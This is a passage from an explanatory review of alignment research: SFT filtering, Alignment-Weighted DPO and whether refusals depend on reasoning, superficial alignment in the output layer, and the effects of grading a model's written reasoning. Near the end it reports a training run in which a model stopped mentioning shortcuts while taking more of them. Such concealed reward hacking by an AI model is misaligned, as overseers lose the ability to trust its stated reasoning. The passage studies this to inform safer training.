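SFT may also pass on the effects of earlier preference training, because its examples can include responses written by models. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, the next post in the series, reports that removing unwanted traits by filtering out the examples that display them often works surprisingly poorly. So even if SFT sets most of a model's values, developers may not be able to choose those values easily by selecting examples.

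### Do refusals depend on reasoning?

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* describes an attempt to distinguish habit from reasons inside a model. The researchers used Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, and trained simple classifiers on the output of each attention head, a small component that moves information between tokens. One set of classifiers was trained to separate safe from unsafe answers, and another to separate true from false answers to reasoning problems.

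Classifiers for safety were nearly 100% accurate at almost every layer. On the reasoning problems, accuracy stayed near chance (50%) through the first 11 layers and rose to just over 60% later. The researchers then disabled the 10% of heads in those first 11 layers whose classifiers had done best on reasoning. Accuracy on reasoning fell to about chance in every layer, while accuracy on safety stayed near 100%. The researchers conclude that refusals don't depend on reasoning.

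The main test does not fully support that conclusion. The classifiers measure whether a model's internal state contains information about safety, but the model might have that information without using it to decide. The researchers report that benchmark tests of the altered models led to the same conclusion, which strengthens the case. But the reasoning signal was weak, and they chose the heads from layers where most classifiers performed close to chance. Disabling the same number of random heads would have been a useful control. The reasoning problems also may not require the kind of reasoning that matters for a refusal, such as working out who could get hurt.

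Their remedy begins with SFT on examples that give written reasons before the answer. Afterward, some responses reasoned correctly but gave an unsafe answer, while others reasoned badly but answered safely. Such mismatches made up about 15% of the remaining failures, which shows that a model's actions can be inconsistent with its stated reasons.

Alignment-Weighted DPO (AW-DPO) therefore gives the reasoning and the final answer separate DPO losses, as HiPO does, with weights w_r and w_a. A judge model scores the harmfulness of each segment. If d_r is the difference between the preferred and rejected reasoning and d_a the difference between the answers, the weights are

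w_r = d_r / (d_r + d_a) and w_a = d_a / (d_r + d_a)

If the preferred reasoning scores 1 point lower for harm and the preferred answer 4 points lower, the reasoning gets a weight of 0.2 and the answer 0.8. If the preferred response has the better answer but the worse reasoning, the reasoning's weight can become negative. For example, if its reasoning scores 1 point higher for harm and its answer 4 points lower, the weights are −0.33 and 1.33. The negative weight correctly pushes the model away from the worse reasoning, but without a further limit, training could keep lowering that part of the loss forever.

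The next table gives the average share of harmful test requests that received a harmful response.

| Model | Safety SFT | Safety SFT with written reasons | DPO | AW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.0% | 7.6% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.3% | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% | 0.9% |

AW-DPO had the lowest rate for every model, but on two of them plain DPO reached about 1%, which left little room for improvement. The two methods also seem to differ in more than segment weights, because the paper lists its DPO baseline as safety SFT followed by DPO, whereas AW-DPO starts from the model trained to write reasons. A separate comparison on Llama 3.1 8B used the same preference data for both methods, and AW-DPO again did better.

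Two further results complicate the idea that better reasoning makes a model safer. Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which are strong at general reasoning, did much worse on the safety tests than the AW-DPO models. The AW-DPO models also remained safe when the researchers made them skip their written reasoning. Training may have improved their unwritten judgment, or it may have given them a more reliable habit of refusing. Testing them on harmless requests that look harmful, like the one about a surprise party, would help to separate these explanations. The main results instead check for lost ability with MMLU, which tests knowledge and doesn't show whether a model refuses too much.

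### How much of alignment fits in the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how much of a chat model's improvement a simple change could reproduce. They froze every layer of a base Llama 2 model except the output layer, which turns the final hidden state into token scores, and trained that layer to match the chat model's next-token probabilities by minimising KL divergence. This training can change which words the model chooses, but not how it processes a given text. They call what the model gains superficial knowledge.

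| Measure | 7B base | 7B, new output layer | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B, new output layer | 13B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 66% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Toxicity score | 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |

The new output layer reproduced all of the improvement in safety and toxicity, but on average only 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% in mathematics. It also brought the KL divergence from the chat model close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens, but larger differences remained later in the response.

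A problem much like the one about pens asked for the total cost of some pastries. The base model added the three prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out the cost of each item ($204, $160 and $330), but added them up to $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694. The change in style helped the model work through the problem in steps, but it didn't fix the addition.

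"Superficial" here describes where the change occurs, so the result doesn't show that safety is only a matter of manner. If the frozen layers already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, the new output layer only has to turn that distinction into a refusal. Im and Li's first experiments, which trained only the output layer, also relied on distinctions the frozen layers already made. The result therefore fits both a refuser whose frozen layers recognise the harm itself and one whose frozen layers recognise only the wording that often goes with it.

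The comparison doesn't isolate preference training either, because the chat models went through SFT as well as RLHF. The test also consisted of openly harmful questions, which require little judgment. A case that requires more, such as weighing a partner's privacy against a user's fear for their safety, might resemble the mathematics more than the refusals.

### What happens when training grades the reasons

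Rewarding good written reasons and penalising bad ones is an obvious step towards a model that reasons from its values, but it can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small, was not a DPO experiment, and didn't contribute to any released model.

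Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by terms related to hacking, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track the number of shortcuts, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the grader's penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

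The easiest way for the model to avoid the penalty was to stop writing about shortcuts. The training changed what the model stated but didn't improve what it did, as we would expect from the argument about values. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

AW-DPO carries some of the same risk, because it also trains on a judge's opinion of the written reasoning. Unlike Google's run, it has a separate loss for the final answer, so a model can't satisfy the objective by changing only its written reasoning. But a model could still learn to write acceptable reasons that have little to do with its answer, and a low rate of harmful responses wouldn't reveal this.

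It may be safer to use pairs of responses that differ in the decision. For the request about a partner's messages, researchers could write a warm and a curt version of both the right decision and the wrong one, then label pairs by the decision alone. The preferred response would be the warmer one about half the time, so warmth would no longer predict the label. The data would also need just as many similar prompts where the right decision is to help, or the model could do well by learning to write "I can't". *Value Drifts* found large shifts under DPO, which suggests that a model can learn from a clear contrast of this kind. To find out whether the model had learned the value, researchers would need to test it on unfamiliar cases where it has to act, without grading how it explains itself.
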